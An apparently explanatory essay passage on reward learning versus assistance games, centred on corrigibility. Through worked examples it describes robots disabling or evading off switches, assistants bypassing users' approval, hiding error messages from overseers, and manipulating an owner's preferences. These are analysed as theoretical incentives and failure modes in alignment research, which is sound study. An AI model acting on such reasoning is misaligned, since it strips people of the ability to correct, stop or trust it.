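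*Shared Autonomy via Hindsight Optimization for Teleoperation and Teaming* (Javdani, Admoni and colleagues, 2017) reports a later experiment that showed a clearer advantage. People used a joystick to control a robot arm and spear one of three bites of food with a fork. The analysis covered 22 participants. The joystick could control only two kinds of movement at a time, so turning the fork to point downwards was slow and tedious. The fork has to point down for every bite, so the new method started turning it immediately. The predict-then-act system gave no help for 69% of the time because its confidence in any one goal was too low. It first helped after an average of 29.4 seconds, while people using the new method finished the whole task in an average of 18.5 seconds.

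People also succeeded more often with the new method and ranked it above predict-then-act. Predict-then-act was not significantly faster than no help. A fully automatic robot was faster still, but it chose the bite itself, and one participant complained that it "did not account for the marshmallow I wanted".

Part of the gap may arise because the predict-then-act system based its confidence on how close the fork was to a bite of food. With a looser rule, the system would have started helping sooner, at the risk of helping with the wrong goal. But no rule of this kind accounts for the fact that turning the fork is useful whichever goal is right.

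The results were mixed when the person and the robot had separate jobs. In a gift-wrapping task, each person tied ribbons around four boxes while a robot stamped them. The predict-then-act robot chose a box once it was 50% sure where the person was going, and then stopped watching. It spent 0.44% of the time close enough to the person's hand to count as a collision, whereas the robot that kept updating its prediction never came that close. But the updating robot moved more slowly, and the whole task took 65.9 seconds instead of 60.6. Separating the two steps let the predict-then-act robot use a better motion planner because it had settled on a destination, although faster replanning would reduce this advantage.

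These studies show that waiting for confidence can be a disadvantage, but they don't compare IRL with a full assistance game. Both systems inferred goals during the task, using a model based on Ziebart and colleagues' method, and both assumed that people ignored the robot's help. But in the grasping study, several people let the robot do most of the work and gave it just enough input to steer it to the right object, while others pushed against it. Javdani's thesis later models how people change their behaviour in response to help.

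### Whether a reward learner can ask or take turns

The two-step design can use **active reward learning**, in which the learning module chooses questions to ask the person. This can make learning much more efficient, but the module still chooses them without information about which answers the planner will need, and the planner still can't start work and ask questions later. In the pie example, active learning gets the robot from 3.3 to 6.5.

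A designer could stop the learning module from asking about paint, the most obvious waste, by giving it a list of likely tasks. But the value of a question also depends on what the robot has already done and what else it knows, as in the vehicle example. As the designer passes more of this information to the learning module, the system becomes more like an assistant.

The robot could also alternate between learning and acting, for example ten steps of each at a time. Shah and his co-authors call this interactive reward learning. They included it because people often suggested it as a fix, and Shah says it doesn't work. That seems too harsh for many tasks, because alternating lets the robot ask again, notice corrections and change its plans.

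Alternating between learning and acting can still lose value in the pie example, because the planner treats the current estimate as final. Suppose the robot has time for half the job before Alice gets home. It picks one of the three pies, say apple, and has no reason to make the crust before the filling, since it expects to need both. If it happens to make the crust first, it can ask Alice and earn 9.5. If it makes the apple filling first, there is a two-thirds chance that it has to make another filling and the pie is late, so this order is worth 10 − 0.5 − 2 = 7.5. The average is 8.5 if both orders are equally likely. If the acting phase is long enough to finish the pie, the robot finishes the one it guessed before Alice gets home, which is worth 3.3 on average.

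Alternating between learning and acting recovers most of the benefit if the pauses come at good moments, but the planner doesn't plan for the next pause by keeping its options open. Tang and colleagues' results show how well later corrections can work when mistakes do little harm. In sessions with human operators on 22 of the tasks, the share of the agent's plans that were impossible to carry out fell from 32.9% to 7.6% after up to two revisions. But the score for the final plan doesn't count any harm from the earlier ones, and a robot can't undo some actions, such as baking a pie.

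Javdani and colleagues' method makes the opposite mistake from the alternating planner. It chooses each action as if the robot were about to learn the person's goal without doing anything to find out. In Alice's kitchen, the robot would correctly make the crust first, because that is the best start for all three pies. But it would then wait for Alice to say something, and would never accept the 0.5 penalty for asking about the filling, because the method assumes the answer will arrive anyway. This matters less in shared autonomy, where the person steers constantly and her movements keep providing information. Javdani and colleagues also cite research suggesting that people get frustrated when a machine keeps asking them questions.

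### When the two designs agree

If a reward learner and an assistant have the same prior, human model and evidence, and neither will learn anything more about the reward, they should do the same thing. Ramachandran and Amir showed that the best plan is then to optimise the mean reward. For example, if Alice were on a plane and the pie had to be ready when she landed, both robots would make it with the filling she most likely wants.

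If more information will arrive, a robot that alternates between learning and acting can still match an assistant, as long as its actions don't affect what it will learn and it can undo them without losing anything. For example, a program might choose the background picture on its owner's computer, while she fills in the same questionnaire about her tastes every Friday. Planning further ahead wouldn't help the program, because it can show whichever picture seems best now and change it after the next questionnaire.

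Now suppose she comments only on the pictures she sees. The program's choice affects what she tells it, so it may be worth showing her an unfamiliar picture for a day to find out whether she likes it. An assistant can work out when to do this, but an alternating planner would do it only by accident. If changing the picture were expensive, the program would also have a reason to wait for the next questionnaire before choosing.

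Recommending a route for a single car journey nearly meets these conditions, since the app can learn from past trips and the driver can usually ignore a bad suggestion. A robot's task usually doesn't meet them when it is cooking for someone or working beside her. Its actions use up ingredients and change what she does next, and she may reveal something important at any moment, for instance by reaching for the off switch.

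## Whether the machine accepts correction and shutdown

A capable system that misunderstands what people want could do serious damage, so they may need to correct it or switch it off. Researchers call a system **corrigible** if it lets people do either.

A machine may resist shutdown even without a survival instinct. If a robot's fixed goal is to fetch coffee, someone could stop it by switching it off, so it has a reason to disable the switch. As Russell puts it, "you can't fetch the coffee if you're dead". *The Off-Switch Game* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) works out when a robot would prefer to leave the switch working.

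### The off-switch game

Suppose a robot is considering an action that is worth U to a person. She knows U, but the robot has only a belief about it. The robot has three options:

1. It can act at once, for instance by disabling the switch first. This is worth U.
2. It can switch itself off, which is worth 0.
3. It can tell her its plan and wait. She then either lets it act, which is worth U, or switches it off, which is worth 0.

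As in any assistance game, the robot is trying to maximise her reward. If she is rational, she lets it act when U is positive and switches it off when U is negative. Waiting is then worth max(U, 0), whatever U turns out to be. Without her decision, the robot has to choose between acting and switching itself off using only its average estimate, so the most it can expect is max(E[U], 0). The gain from waiting is

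E[max(U, 0)] − max(E[U], 0)

The gain is never negative, because max(U, 0) is always at least as large as both U and 0, so its average is at least as large as both E[U] and 0. The gain is positive whenever the robot assigns some probability to U being positive and some to U being negative. Her decision then has value as information, like Alice's answer about the pie filling.

For example, a robot is about to clear a desk by throwing away a pile of papers. This is worth 10 if the papers are rubbish, which the robot estimates is 60% likely, and −8 if their owner needs them, which it estimates is 40% likely.

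| Option | Expected value |
|---|---|
| Throw the papers away | 0.6 × 10 − 0.4 × 8 = 2.8 |
| Switch itself off | 0 |
| Wait for the owner's decision | 0.6 × 10 + 0.4 × 0 = 6 |

The gain from waiting is 3.2, which is the expected loss she prevents. If the robot were 99% sure the papers were rubbish, it would still gain by waiting, but only 0.08.

### A person who sometimes presses the wrong button

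Now suppose the owner makes the wrong decision with probability ε. Waiting is then worth

0.6 × 10 × (1 − ε) − 0.4 × 8 × ε = 6 − 9.2ε

This is more than 2.8 only if ε is below about 0.35. If the robot is 99% sure that the papers are rubbish, acting is worth 9.82 and waiting is worth 9.9 − 9.98ε, so waiting is better only if ε is below about 0.008. A robot this confident should ignore an owner who is wrong one time in a hundred, because nearly all her mistakes would stop it from doing something useful.

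The limit also depends on how bad the bad outcome is. When the robot would otherwise act, it should wait if

ε < expected loss / (expected loss + expected gain)

where the loss and the gain are each weighted by their probability. Suppose an action is worth 10 with probability 99.9% and −1,000 with probability 0.1%. The expected loss is 1 and the expected gain is 9.99, so the limit is about 9%. A very confident robot can therefore have good reason to defer to a fairly unreliable person, provided that it gives some probability to a disaster she might notice.

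In *Revisiting the shutdown problem*, Thorstad (2026) makes a similar point about a theorem Elliott Thornley published in 2024. Thornley proved that, under certain conditions, an agent that expects a better outcome if nobody presses its shutdown button will try to prevent anyone from pressing it. Thorstad replies that the theorem describes an agent nobody has yet asked to stop. A request to stop is evidence that continuing may be disastrous. Suppose that, in the last example, people ask the robot to stop in 99% of the cases where continuing would be disastrous and in 1% of other cases. After a request, the robot's probability of disaster rises from 0.1% to about 9%, and the expected value of continuing falls from about 9 to about −81. This argument requires the robot to care about what people want, which an assistance game assumes.

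People probably make fewer mistakes when more is at stake, so a constant ε is too simple. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues use the Boltzmann-rational model, which for two options gives

P(she lets it act) = 1 / (1 + exp(−βU))

If the robot's belief about U is a normal distribution with mean μ and variance σ², the gain from waiting is

σ² × E[slope] − |μ| × P(correction)

The slope is how quickly her probability of letting the robot act rises with U, and a correction is a decision that overrules what the robot would have done by itself. The first term is what the robot gains because her decisions depend on U. The second is what it would lose if the switch were triggered at random. If a self-driving car is taking a toddler to preschool, the second term dominates, because the car already has enough information to choose the right action and the toddler's use of an off button would add very little.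 *A Game-Theoretic Analysis of the Off-Switch Game* (2017) extends the analysis to any belief and any pattern of human error, and reduces the robot's choice to five summary statistics.

A designer can't solve the problem just by making the robot very uncertain. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues simulated a designer who controls how uncertain a robot is about its customers' preferences. Adding uncertainty strengthened the robot's incentive to wait, but adding more than the evidence justified made the robot less useful. The loss was greater when the robot had more actions to choose from.

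### Which feature produces the incentive

The result does not show that uncertainty alone makes a machine corrigible. A comparison of three robots that have seen the same evidence about the papers shows what else is needed. The first uses IRL and keeps only the most likely value of U. The second uses Bayesian IRL and keeps the whole distribution, but it assumes that it will learn nothing more from the owner, so it plans as if the switch goes off at random with probability p. The third is an assistant that treats the owner's decision as evidence about U.

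| Robot | Expected value of acting | Expected value of waiting |
|---|---|---|
| IRL with a point estimate | 10 | 10 × (1 − ε) |
| IRL with a distribution but no further human input | 2.8 | 2.8 × (1 − p) |
| Assistant | 2.8 | 6 − 9.2ε |

The robot with the point estimate never gains by waiting, and it loses if the owner makes any mistakes. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues prove that a robot certain of U should wait only for a perfectly rational person. *The AI off-switch problem as a signalling game* (2025) contains a similar proof for a person who judges the value of each option with some error. Waiting for such a person sometimes leads to the worse option, so it can't beat choosing the better one directly.

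The Bayesian IRL robot is as uncertain as the assistant, but it has no incentive to wait either. If her decision doesn't depend on U, waiting only adds a chance that a worthwhile action won't happen. The incentive comes from combining uncertainty about U with planning that treats her decision as information about U.

An assistance POMDP is enough for a robot to accept correction and shutdown, since the owner doesn't have to teach the robot anything. An engineer could also add this behavior to an IRL robot by letting it learn during deployment and plan for what it will learn, but the robot would then effectively be an assistant.

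A robot that merely alternates between learning and acting can pause when its owner reaches for the off switch, update its belief about what she wants and agree to stop. But it doesn't consider what she might tell it later when it plans, so it would disable the switch if that saved a little time.

Whether a person can correct a robot also depends on how the robot models her. It can treat her actions as evidence but give them too little weight for her to correct it. Lazarski and Fernández Fisac find this in their block-building task when the person wants the wide shape but a literal robot initially gives that shape a probability below one third. If she builds at the side, the robot doesn't change its plan, and if she builds on top, it adds the side block that completes the tall shape. They call the robot "short-term incorrigible" because she gets the tall shape whatever she does.

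The person can correct a pragmatic robot, no matter how low a probability it initially assigned to the wide shape. The proof applies if she reliably picks the more informative action, even when that action is only slightly better for her. Pressing an off switch is easier to interpret than placing a block because people have few reasons to press one except to stop the machine.

### Whether a robot should obey every order

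Shutdown is only one order a person might give. *Should Robots be Obedient?* (Milli, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues, 2017) studies a robot that receives an order at every step and decides whether to follow it. The robot treats each order as evidence about θ, then takes the action with the highest expected reward.

"Should Robots be Obedient?" proves that the best possible robot obeys every order if and only if the person is rational. If she never makes mistakes, her latest order is the best action under all preferences θ that fit her orders so far, so no other action can have a higher expected reward. If she does make mistakes, the robot eventually learns θ well enough to recognise them, so a robot that always obeys misses the reward it could have gained by correcting them.

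Some disobedience is therefore good for the person. For example, Milli and colleagues say a self-driving car should let its owner take over if it is driving too fast in snow, but shouldn't let a child switch it to manual mode by accident. However, the benefit of disobedience depends on the robot having the right model. Suppose a car assumes that its owner cares only about time and distance, and she tells it to take a longer, slower road because the road is well lit. No weighting of time and distance makes that road the best one, so the car will refuse, even if this is her first order.

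In simulations, robots that lacked some of the features people cared about disobeyed too often, and some did worse than a robot that always obeyed. Robots with irrelevant extra features obeyed more than they would have with the right model, but they still did better than the robot that always obeyed. An engineer who is unsure whether a feature matters should therefore include it.

Milli and colleagues also found advantages in a simpler robot. The best robot combines the orders with a prior, but the simpler one uses the **maximum-likelihood estimate**, the θ that makes the orders most probable. With suitable limits on the size of θ, the simpler robot follows the first order whenever any IRL robot would. Unlike the best robot's actions, its actions don't depend on how reliable it assumes the person to be.

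The simpler robot can check its own model by obeying the first ten orders and working out, for each one, whether it would have obeyed if that had been the only order it had received. A robot with the right features should nearly always find that it would have. If it often finds that it would not, it is probably missing features and should keep obeying. In the simulations, this check improved the results of robots with missing features and did no lasting harm to the others. Milli and colleagues conclude that robots should eventually decide for themselves when to obey, but should err on the side of obedience until their models are better.

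### When the robot's model rules out the truth

Carey (2017), in *Incorrigibility in the CIRL Framework*, objects that people most need an off switch when the robot's design is flawed, and that such a flaw can also remove the robot's incentive to respect the switch. A robot whose prior gives no probability to U being negative gains nothing by waiting and interprets any press of the switch as a mistake.

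In Carey's example, a robot chooses between a safe action worth 1 and a risky one worth 2 − 52θ. The reward parameter θ is 0 or 1 with equal probability, so the risky action is worth either 2 or −50. In 10% of cases, a programming error has turned the minus sign into a plus, and the faulty robot values the risky action at 2 or 54. It prefers the risky action under both values of θ, so nothing that it learns about θ will change its mind, and it ignores an order to shut down. There is a 5% chance that the robot is faulty and θ is 1. Even if everything goes perfectly in all other cases, the expected value is

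0.5 × 2 + 0.45 × 1 − 0.05 × 50 = −1.05

A hard-coded switch that shuts the robot down on command, whatever the robot believes, does better here. The person can order the safe action first and shutdown second. A working robot takes the safe action and earns 1. A faulty one starts on the risky action, then shuts down before doing any harm and earns 0, so the expected value is 0.9. But if the faulty robot can find a route that keeps it out of reach of the switch, it will take that route, and the expected value becomes negative again.

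Designers could try to remove this incentive by rewarding the robot for shutting down. Carey shows that a large reward makes even a working robot shut itself down. If the reward only matches what the robot would have earned by carrying on, the robot has almost no preference, so a slight benefit from avoiding the switch is enough to make it do so.

Carissa Cullen and colleagues have since tried another approach, training agents to have no preference between being shut down earlier or later. Thorstad points out that this can make an agent worse at its task. In one grid world, an agent collects coins and can press a button to extend the game from two steps to five. An agent trained this way presses the button only half the time, however many coins it could collect in the extra steps.

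Carey recommends that shutdown depend on as little as possible, such as one small module that engineers have checked, rather than on the whole prior and reward function. If engineers build such a module into an assistant, the assistant's uncertainty would give it a reason not to interfere with the module when its model is roughly right, and the module would offer some protection when the model is wrong.

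### When the robot has nothing left to learn

Even a robot that starts out deferring to people may stop once it has learned enough about them. Eliezer Yudkowsky and his organisation, the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), call this the problem of **fully updated deference**. *CHAI, Assistance Games, And Fully-Updated Deference* (2022), a post on the blog Astral Codex Ten, describes the argument as MIRI's attempt to persuade Russell's research group at Berkeley that the group's approach to safety won't work.

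In the off-switch game, the robot can learn about U only from the person's decision. Suppose it could instead disable the switch, watch her until it knew U, and then choose for itself. In the papers' example, this is worth 6, minus any utility lost by watching. If she decides wrongly 5% of the time, deferring to her is worth 6 − 9.2 × 0.05 = 5.54, so the robot will disable the switch if watching her loses less than 0.46 in utility.

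Hadfield-Menell and colleagues acknowledge this limitation in their conclusion. *The Veto Variable* (2026) analyses human override as a disadvantage to an agent whatever its goal, and treats an agent uncertain of its goal as the strongest counterexample. It adds that such an agent will defer only if its uncertainty is well calibrated and it can't get the same information elsewhere.

If the robot's model is right, disabling the switch does little harm in this example, because the robot goes on to do what the person wants more reliably than she would have chosen it. Disabling the switch is dangerous if the model is wrong. A robot that expects to learn nothing more will optimise its mean reward, as Ramachandran and Amir showed, and so will behave as if it had a fixed objective. If that objective is far from what people want, they will try to switch the robot off. But the robot has already taken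 their behaviour into account, so it has no reason to let them. A robot that can predict this outcome may resist shutdown from the start, to use what it will learn later.

The Astral Codex Ten post describes an AI that tries to satisfy human preferences and plans to fill the universe with paperclips in people's favourite colour. It is unsure which colour that is, so it has a reason to ask people. But if it is certain that people want paperclips, nothing they do will teach it otherwise.

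The best reply is that the prior must give some probability to the true θ. Milli and colleagues, who include Russell, rely on this condition in their proof about obedience. Under this condition, the robot's estimate approaches the true θ as the orders accumulate. A fully updated robot would then share the person's preferences and resist her only when she was making a mistake.

This reply is correct but hard to put into practice. Nobody knows how to list everything people might care about, and a robot whose prior leaves something out may not detect the omission. Carey adds that reasoning about every possible reward is intractable. A real system would have to use approximations, any of which could accidentally exclude the true reward.

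Uncertainty can still help despite this objection. A robot with a fixed wrong objective has a reason to resist correction from the start, while an uncertain robot has a reason to accept it for as long as people are its best source of information. During that time, people may discover what is wrong with the robot's model. How long this lasts depends on what else the robot can learn from, which a designer can only partly control.

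### When the person and the robot see different things

The person in the off-switch game knows everything relevant that the robot knows. The user of an advanced AI system is unlikely to, since the system may have read the code it is about to run when the user has not. *The Partially Observable Off-Switch Game* (Garber, Subramani and colleagues, 2024) lets each player see only part of the situation, and finds that an assistant may have a reason to bypass even a perfectly rational person.

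In their main example, a person wants to delete some files. Her computer runs version 1.0 or 2.0 of its operating system, and only she knows which. The assistant has obtained some code for the job, and only the assistant knows whether it is legacy code, written for version 1.0, or modern code, written for version 2.0. The four combinations are equally likely, and not running the code is worth 0. Running it is worth:

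| Her system | Legacy code | Modern code |
|---|---|---|
| Version 1.0 | 3 | −5 |
| Version 2.0 | −1 | 5 |

If the assistant always asks permission, her best policy is to refuse on version 1.0, where the average reward from running the code is −1, and agree on version 2.0, where it is 2. The expected value is then (−1 + 5) / 4 = 1. The assistant can do better by asking only about modern code and running legacy code without asking, which loses at most 1. If her answers stay the same, the expected value rises to (3 − 1 + 5) / 4 = 1.75, the highest the two can achieve. Under this policy, the assistant runs code without asking her half the time, even though its reward is identical to hers.

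Garber and colleagues prove that the original result still holds if the person knows everything relevant that the assistant knows, even if neither sees the whole situation. In that case, there is an optimal pair of policies in which the assistant always defers to the person. If the assistant instead knows everything relevant that the person knows, there is an optimal pair in which it never defers.

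Between these extremes, giving the person more information can make the assistant defer less. In another version of the example, the system may be version 1.0, 1.1 or 2.0, and there are two types of code, A and B:

| Her system | Code A | Code B |
|---|---|---|
| Version 1.0 | 1 | −5 |
| Version 1.1 | −2 | 3 |
| Version 2.0 | 3 | 3 |

If she can see only the first digit of the version number, the assistant should always ask. She agrees only if the version is 2.0, and the expected value is 1. If she can see the whole number, the assistant should run code A without asking and ask only about code B. She then refuses if the version is 1.0 and agrees otherwise, which raises the expected value to 4/3.

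This happens partly because asking is a signal. When the assistant asks only about code B, she can infer from the question which code it has and use her extra knowledge to give a better answer. But Garber and colleagues found the same pattern even when the person ignores what the question implies. More information also lets the players run the code in new combinations of circumstances, and the best of these may involve less asking. Giving the assistant less information can also make it defer less.

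If the assistant can report everything it has seen, there is an optimal policy pair in which it always defers. In the first example, it could tell her whether its code was legacy or modern and let her decide. She would run the code only when it matched her system, for an expected value of (3 + 5) / 4 = 2. But when the assistant can choose from only a limited set of messages, adding one to the set can make it defer less. Garber and colleagues constructed games in which this changes its best policy from always deferring to almost never deferring.

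These policies earn the person the highest expected reward, but Garber and colleagues argue that the reward in the model may leave out part of what she wants. If it does, an assistant that bypasses her to earn more of that reward may harm her, and she will have lost the chance to stop the assistant.

### Hiding information from the person

To use an off switch well, a person also needs to know what the machine is doing. Emmons and colleagues define **observation interference** as choosing an action that gives the person less information than another action with the same effect on the world and the same immediate reward.

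An assistance game often discourages the assistant from interfering with what the person sees. In an example from Emmons and colleagues, an assistant installs software on a computer that isn't recording error messages, and the installation fails half the time. The person then decides whether to run an experiment, which is worth 1 if the software works and −2 if it doesn't. Without error messages she shouldn't run it, so she earns 0. If the assistant turns on the messages first, she can run the experiment only when the installation has worked, and the expected value is 0.5. In RLHF, by contrast, a model can get a better rating by hiding error messages. Emmons and colleagues prove that in an assistance game, an assistant that knows nothing the person doesn't know never needs to interfere with what she sees.

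An assistant with private knowledge can sometimes help a person by hiding options from her. Suppose she is choosing from a list of three versions of a program. Only one works on her computer, and only the assistant knows which. It can't send her a message, but it can remove entries from the list. If it leaves the list alone, she has a one-in-three chance of picking the right version. If it removes the two that don't work, she is certain to pick it, even if she doesn't know that the assistant changed the list.

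Whether this should count as hiding information depends on what she knows about the assistant. If she knows that it removes only versions that don't work, she learns more from the shorter list than from the full one. Emmons and colleagues prove that if interference means that the assistant's policy as a whole leaves her less informed, there is always an optimal pair of policies without it. They also prove that the assistant never needs to remove anything if it can send her messages without limit or penalty. In practice, reading messages takes time and people misunderstand them, so some incentive to interfere is likely to remain.

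Human error can also give the assistant a reason to withhold information. Suppose a person must choose between two settings for a command. One is worth 0, and the other is worth either 1 or 7 with equal probability. The assistant can show her the full manual, which gives the exact values, or a summary that shows only which setting is better. After reading the summary, she expects the better setting to be worth 4. If she is Boltzmann-rational with β = 1, she picks it 98% of the time, for an expected value of 3.93. After reading the manual, she almost always picks the better setting when it is worth 7, but only 73% of the time when it is worth 1, so the expected value is 3.86. The assistant therefore shows her the summary. This helps her if the assistant's model of her mistakes is right, but a person who would have read the manual carefully loses information and gains nothing.

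## The objection that both assume too much about people

Inverse reinforcement learning and assistance games both need a model of human behavior to infer what a person wants from what she does. For example, an assistant that withholds a manual because it expects its user to choose badly after reading it needs to be right about the mistakes she would make. The objection is that neither approach has a good enough model, and that observing people more closely will not provide one.

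### One behaviour, opposite desires

Suppose a woman drinks coffee every morning and again every evening, and then sleeps badly. Her friends would probably say that she wants the morning coffee and would be better off without the evening one. Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, divide an explanation like this into a reward function and a **planner**, a rule that turns any reward function into a policy. The planner contains all of a person's skill, biases and mistakes. A planner and a reward explain her behaviour if the planner, given that reward, produces the policy she follows. Many pairs do:

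| Planner | Reward | What a robot should do |
|---|---|---|
| She picks whatever is worth most | +1 for coffee at either time | Make both cups |
| She picks whatever is worth least | −1 for coffee at either time | Make neither |
| She follows a habit, whatever she wants | 0 for everything | Anything |
| She chooses well in the morning and gives in to a craving in the evening | +1 for morning coffee, −1 for evening coffee | Make only the morning cup |

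All four pairs predict the same behaviour, even though the first two have opposite rewards. The second pair is absurd, but nothing the woman does rules it out. Armstrong and Mindermann prove that any reward function can explain any policy. They pair the reward with a planner that ignores it, as in the third row.

This problem is worse than the ambiguity that IRL faces with a correct human model. Watching someone in a second building can show whether she wants the café or just likes pressing the left button, but not whether she picks the best option or the worst one, because reversing both the planner and the reward leaves her behaviour unchanged in every building. Without any assumption about the planner, the robot also has no safe policy. Whatever it does, its regret under some possible reward is at least half the largest regret any policy could have under any reward.

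Opposite rewards can also explain a sensible person's behavior. In another of Armstrong and Mindermann's examples, Alice is playing poker against Bob and holds a full house. Only one pair of cards in Bob's hand would beat her, but he has been betting very confidently. She calls. She may want to win money and expect to win because of the odds, or she may want to flatter Bob by letting him win and expect to lose because of his confidence. For this hand, the two rewards are negatives of each other, and calling is a reasonable choice under both.

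A friend could probably find out what Alice wants by watching her play a hand in which she knows Bob's cards. But the friend would rely on a lot of prior knowledge about how people think, which a robot would need to get from somewhere.

### Why simplicity doesn't settle it

When several theories fit the same data, scientists usually prefer the simplest. Armstrong and Mindermann test whether this would help by measuring the complexity of an explanation as the length of the shortest computer program that produces it. Their argument has two steps:

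1. Anyone who has a planner and a reward can get the policy by running one on the other. The policy is therefore at most slightly more complex than any pair that explains it.
2. Anyone who has the policy can build the first kind of pair in the table with one short instruction: give a reward of 1 to whatever the policy does and 0 to everything else, and have the planner pick the highest reward.

Writing K for complexity, this gives

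K(she never makes a mistake) ≤ K(policy) + a little ≤ K(any pair that explains the policy) + a little more

Three explanations of her behaviour are therefore about as simple as an explanation can be: that she never makes a mistake, that she always picks the worst option, and that she wants nothing. A robot that prefers simple explanations has no reason to reject any of them in favour of her friends' explanation.

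Favoring simpler explanations also fails to distinguish a reward from its opposite. Reversing both the planner and the reward adds about two minus signs to the program, so the true explanation and the reversed one are almost equally complex.

Both results assume a reasonable programming language, since someone could always invent one in which the true explanation is a single character. Armstrong and Mindermann also conjecture that the sensible explanation is much more complex than the three degenerate ones. They argue that it must specify how strong each bias is in each situation, and that biases are irregular. In one experiment, an irrelevant number changed how much people would pay for things, and the effect seemed larger for chocolate than for wine. The conjecture is plausible, but the objection doesn't depend on it, because a robot that can't distinguish a reward from its opposite already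 has a serious problem.

On this account, the robot needs some **normative assumptions**, which are beliefs about which rewards are likely and what counts as a mistake. It can't learn these from observed behaviour, however much it observes. People must share some of these assumptions, because they often agree about what someone else wants. So the result shows that a robot must be given some assumptions, but it doesn't show how many.

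Looking inside the person might reduce how much we have to assume about them. If Alice were a computer program that calculated her chance of winning from the cards and called when it was above 50%, she would clearly be playing for money. But this conclusion relies on knowing that the number labelled as her chance of winning really represents it, and a brain has no such labels.

### Unlimited data

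Paul Christiano, one of the researchers who developed RLHF, reaches a similar conclusion by making the problem as easy as he can. He imagines a machine with unlimited computing power and a complete table of what a person would do after any possible sequence of observations. The machine only has to find a reasonable approximation of what that person wants. Christiano calls this the "easy goal inference problem" and thinks it is still far from solved.

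More data makes a machine better at predicting a person, but even a perfect prediction only allows the machine to copy her. To do better than she does, the machine needs a model of her mistakes so that it can discard them. Christiano therefore calls this model "the main affair" and expects it to be as hard to write as a complete model of human behaviour. Ordinary machine learning can't find it either, because a model that separates her mistakes from her preferences incorrectly can predict her behaviour as well as the right one.

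His argument also applies to assistance games, because the approach he criticises includes machines that work alongside the user and ask clarifying questions. The table already contains her answer to every question, so asking her gives the machine no new information.

Christiano accepts that simple error models work in narrow tasks, such as driving from one place to another, where people behave fairly rationally. He doubts they would work for designing a city or running a company. The objection is therefore weak against a route planner designed to match a taxi driver, and strongest where people want a machine to make better decisions than they can.

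### Which errors in the human model matter

A designer who supplies assumptions will still get them slightly wrong. Researchers call a mismatch between the assumed model and the truth **misspecification**. Designers could tolerate small errors in the model of the human if these caused only small errors in the inferred reward.

Skalse and Abate (2022), in *Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, asked which errors an IRL method can tolerate if it has unlimited data. A method that assumes perfect choices tolerates none. The Boltzmann-rational model does better:

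| What the robot has wrong | Effect on the inferred reward |
|---|---|
| β, how reliably the person chooses | It still ranks all policies correctly |
| The pattern of her mistakes, if she tries every action sometimes and the best ones most often | It still has the right optimal policies |
| The discount factor γ | No guarantee |
| The transition probabilities | No guarantee |

A wrong β is harmless here because only the product of β and the reward affects her choices. If the robot assumes that β is 1 when it is 2, it infers a reward twice as large, and doubling every reward doesn't change which policy is best. *Inferring Transferable Rewards via Active Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026) uses the same fact to treat a person with an unexpected β as one with a rescaled reward. The paper's upper bound on the resulting loss grows with the square of the mismatch, so the bound is a hundred times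 larger when β is double what the robot assumed than when β is 10% higher than assumed.

However, β mattered in the office-supplies task, where it determined whether two staples were enough evidence to make 90 more. The robot saw only one move, and the task fixed the scale of the reward, since a paperclip and a staple were together worth 1. A designer can ignore β only if there is plenty of data and nothing else depends on the scale.

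The second row covers many kinds of human error, but not the evening coffee. The woman makes that mistake every day, so her most common evening action is the wrong one, and the robot will treat it as a preference.

The last two rows are more surprising. In *Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification* (2024), Skalse and Abate proved that a nearly correct discount factor may not lead to a nearly correct reward, although they had expected in 2022 that it would. They measure the distance between two rewards on a scale where 0 means that the rewards rank all policies identically, 1 means that they rank them in opposite orders, and about 0.5 means that they are unrelated. If the discount factor or the transition probabilities are wrong by any amount, the learned reward cannot be guaranteed to be less than 0.5 from the true one.

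A version of their example with numbers shows why. A woman can go straight home from work, or go to the park first and then home. Consider two possible rewards:

| | Straight home | Work to park | Park to home |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reward A | 5 | 1 | 3 |
| Reward B | 5 | 181 | −197 |

With γ = 0.9, going through the park is worth 1 + 0.9 × 3 = 3.7 under reward A and 181 − 0.9 × 197 = 3.7 under reward B. She goes straight home under both, so a robot that assumes γ = 0.9 can't distinguish the two rewards. But if the correct γ is 0.89, the park route is worth 3.67 under A and 5.67 under B, and a robot that has learned B will take her through the park.

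Few people would consider reward B a serious possibility. The theorem's main weakness as an argument against IRL is that it concerns the worst case, where a single strange reward is enough to rule out a guarantee. Skalse and Abate acknowledge that excluding such rewards might restore the guarantee, but the designer would then have to be sure that the true reward isn't among those excluded, which is again an assumption about what people want. Nor can the designer rely on getting γ exactly right, since published estimates of how people discount the future vary widely.

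Small errors in the observed behaviour can also mislead the robot. If someone chooses coffee over tea 50.1% of the time, a robot using a Boltzmann model with β = 1 infers that coffee is worth 0.004 more to her. If a finite sample puts the figure at 49.9%, the robot infers the opposite preference. This does little harm if she hardly cares what she drinks, but Skalse and Abate prove that the problem remains even if the robot considers only rewards of a substantial fixed size.

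Their longer treatment, *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2024), finds that the negative results need very few assumptions, so more realistic human models will probably have the same weakness. It leaves open what happens with models of risk aversion and of **hyperbolic discounting**, in which people give extra weight to immediate rewards. It also cites experiments by Chan, Critch and Dragan in which wrong human models caused large errors in the inferred reward, but better models reduced those errors. The improvement is encouraging for designers, who don't need a guarantee for every conceivable reward.

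Stronger assumptions about the person's mistakes can also produce positive results. *Inferring Transferable Rewards via Active Inverse Reinforcement Learning* assumes that her behaviour in every environment fits some reward close to her true one. This allows for slight confusion about the task, but not for a large, consistent bias, which worries Armstrong and Mindermann.

### What an assistance game changes

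An assistance game still needs a model of how people behave, and a wrong model can do damage in more ways than in IRL. In IRL, it distorts the estimate of the reward. In an assistance game, the robot also uses the model to decide which questions to ask, to judge whether an objection is a mistake, and to predict how the person will react to its actions. Those actions then affect what evidence it sees next. But the person can still object when something goes wrong, which helps as long as the robot's model lets it treat the objection as evidence.

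Armstrong and Mindermann point out a further danger, which is that a robot may be able to change what the person does. An algorithm might show people manipulative adverts and then conclude from their purchases that they love the product. Suppose a robot can leave its owner alone, which is worth 10, or persuade her to pursue something that is very easy to provide. It is 90% sure that this would only distract her from what she wants, lowering the value to 5. But it gives a 10% chance to the theory that whatever she pursues is what she wants, in which case persuading her is worth 100. The expected value of persuading her is

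0.9 × 5 + 0.1 × 100 = 14.5

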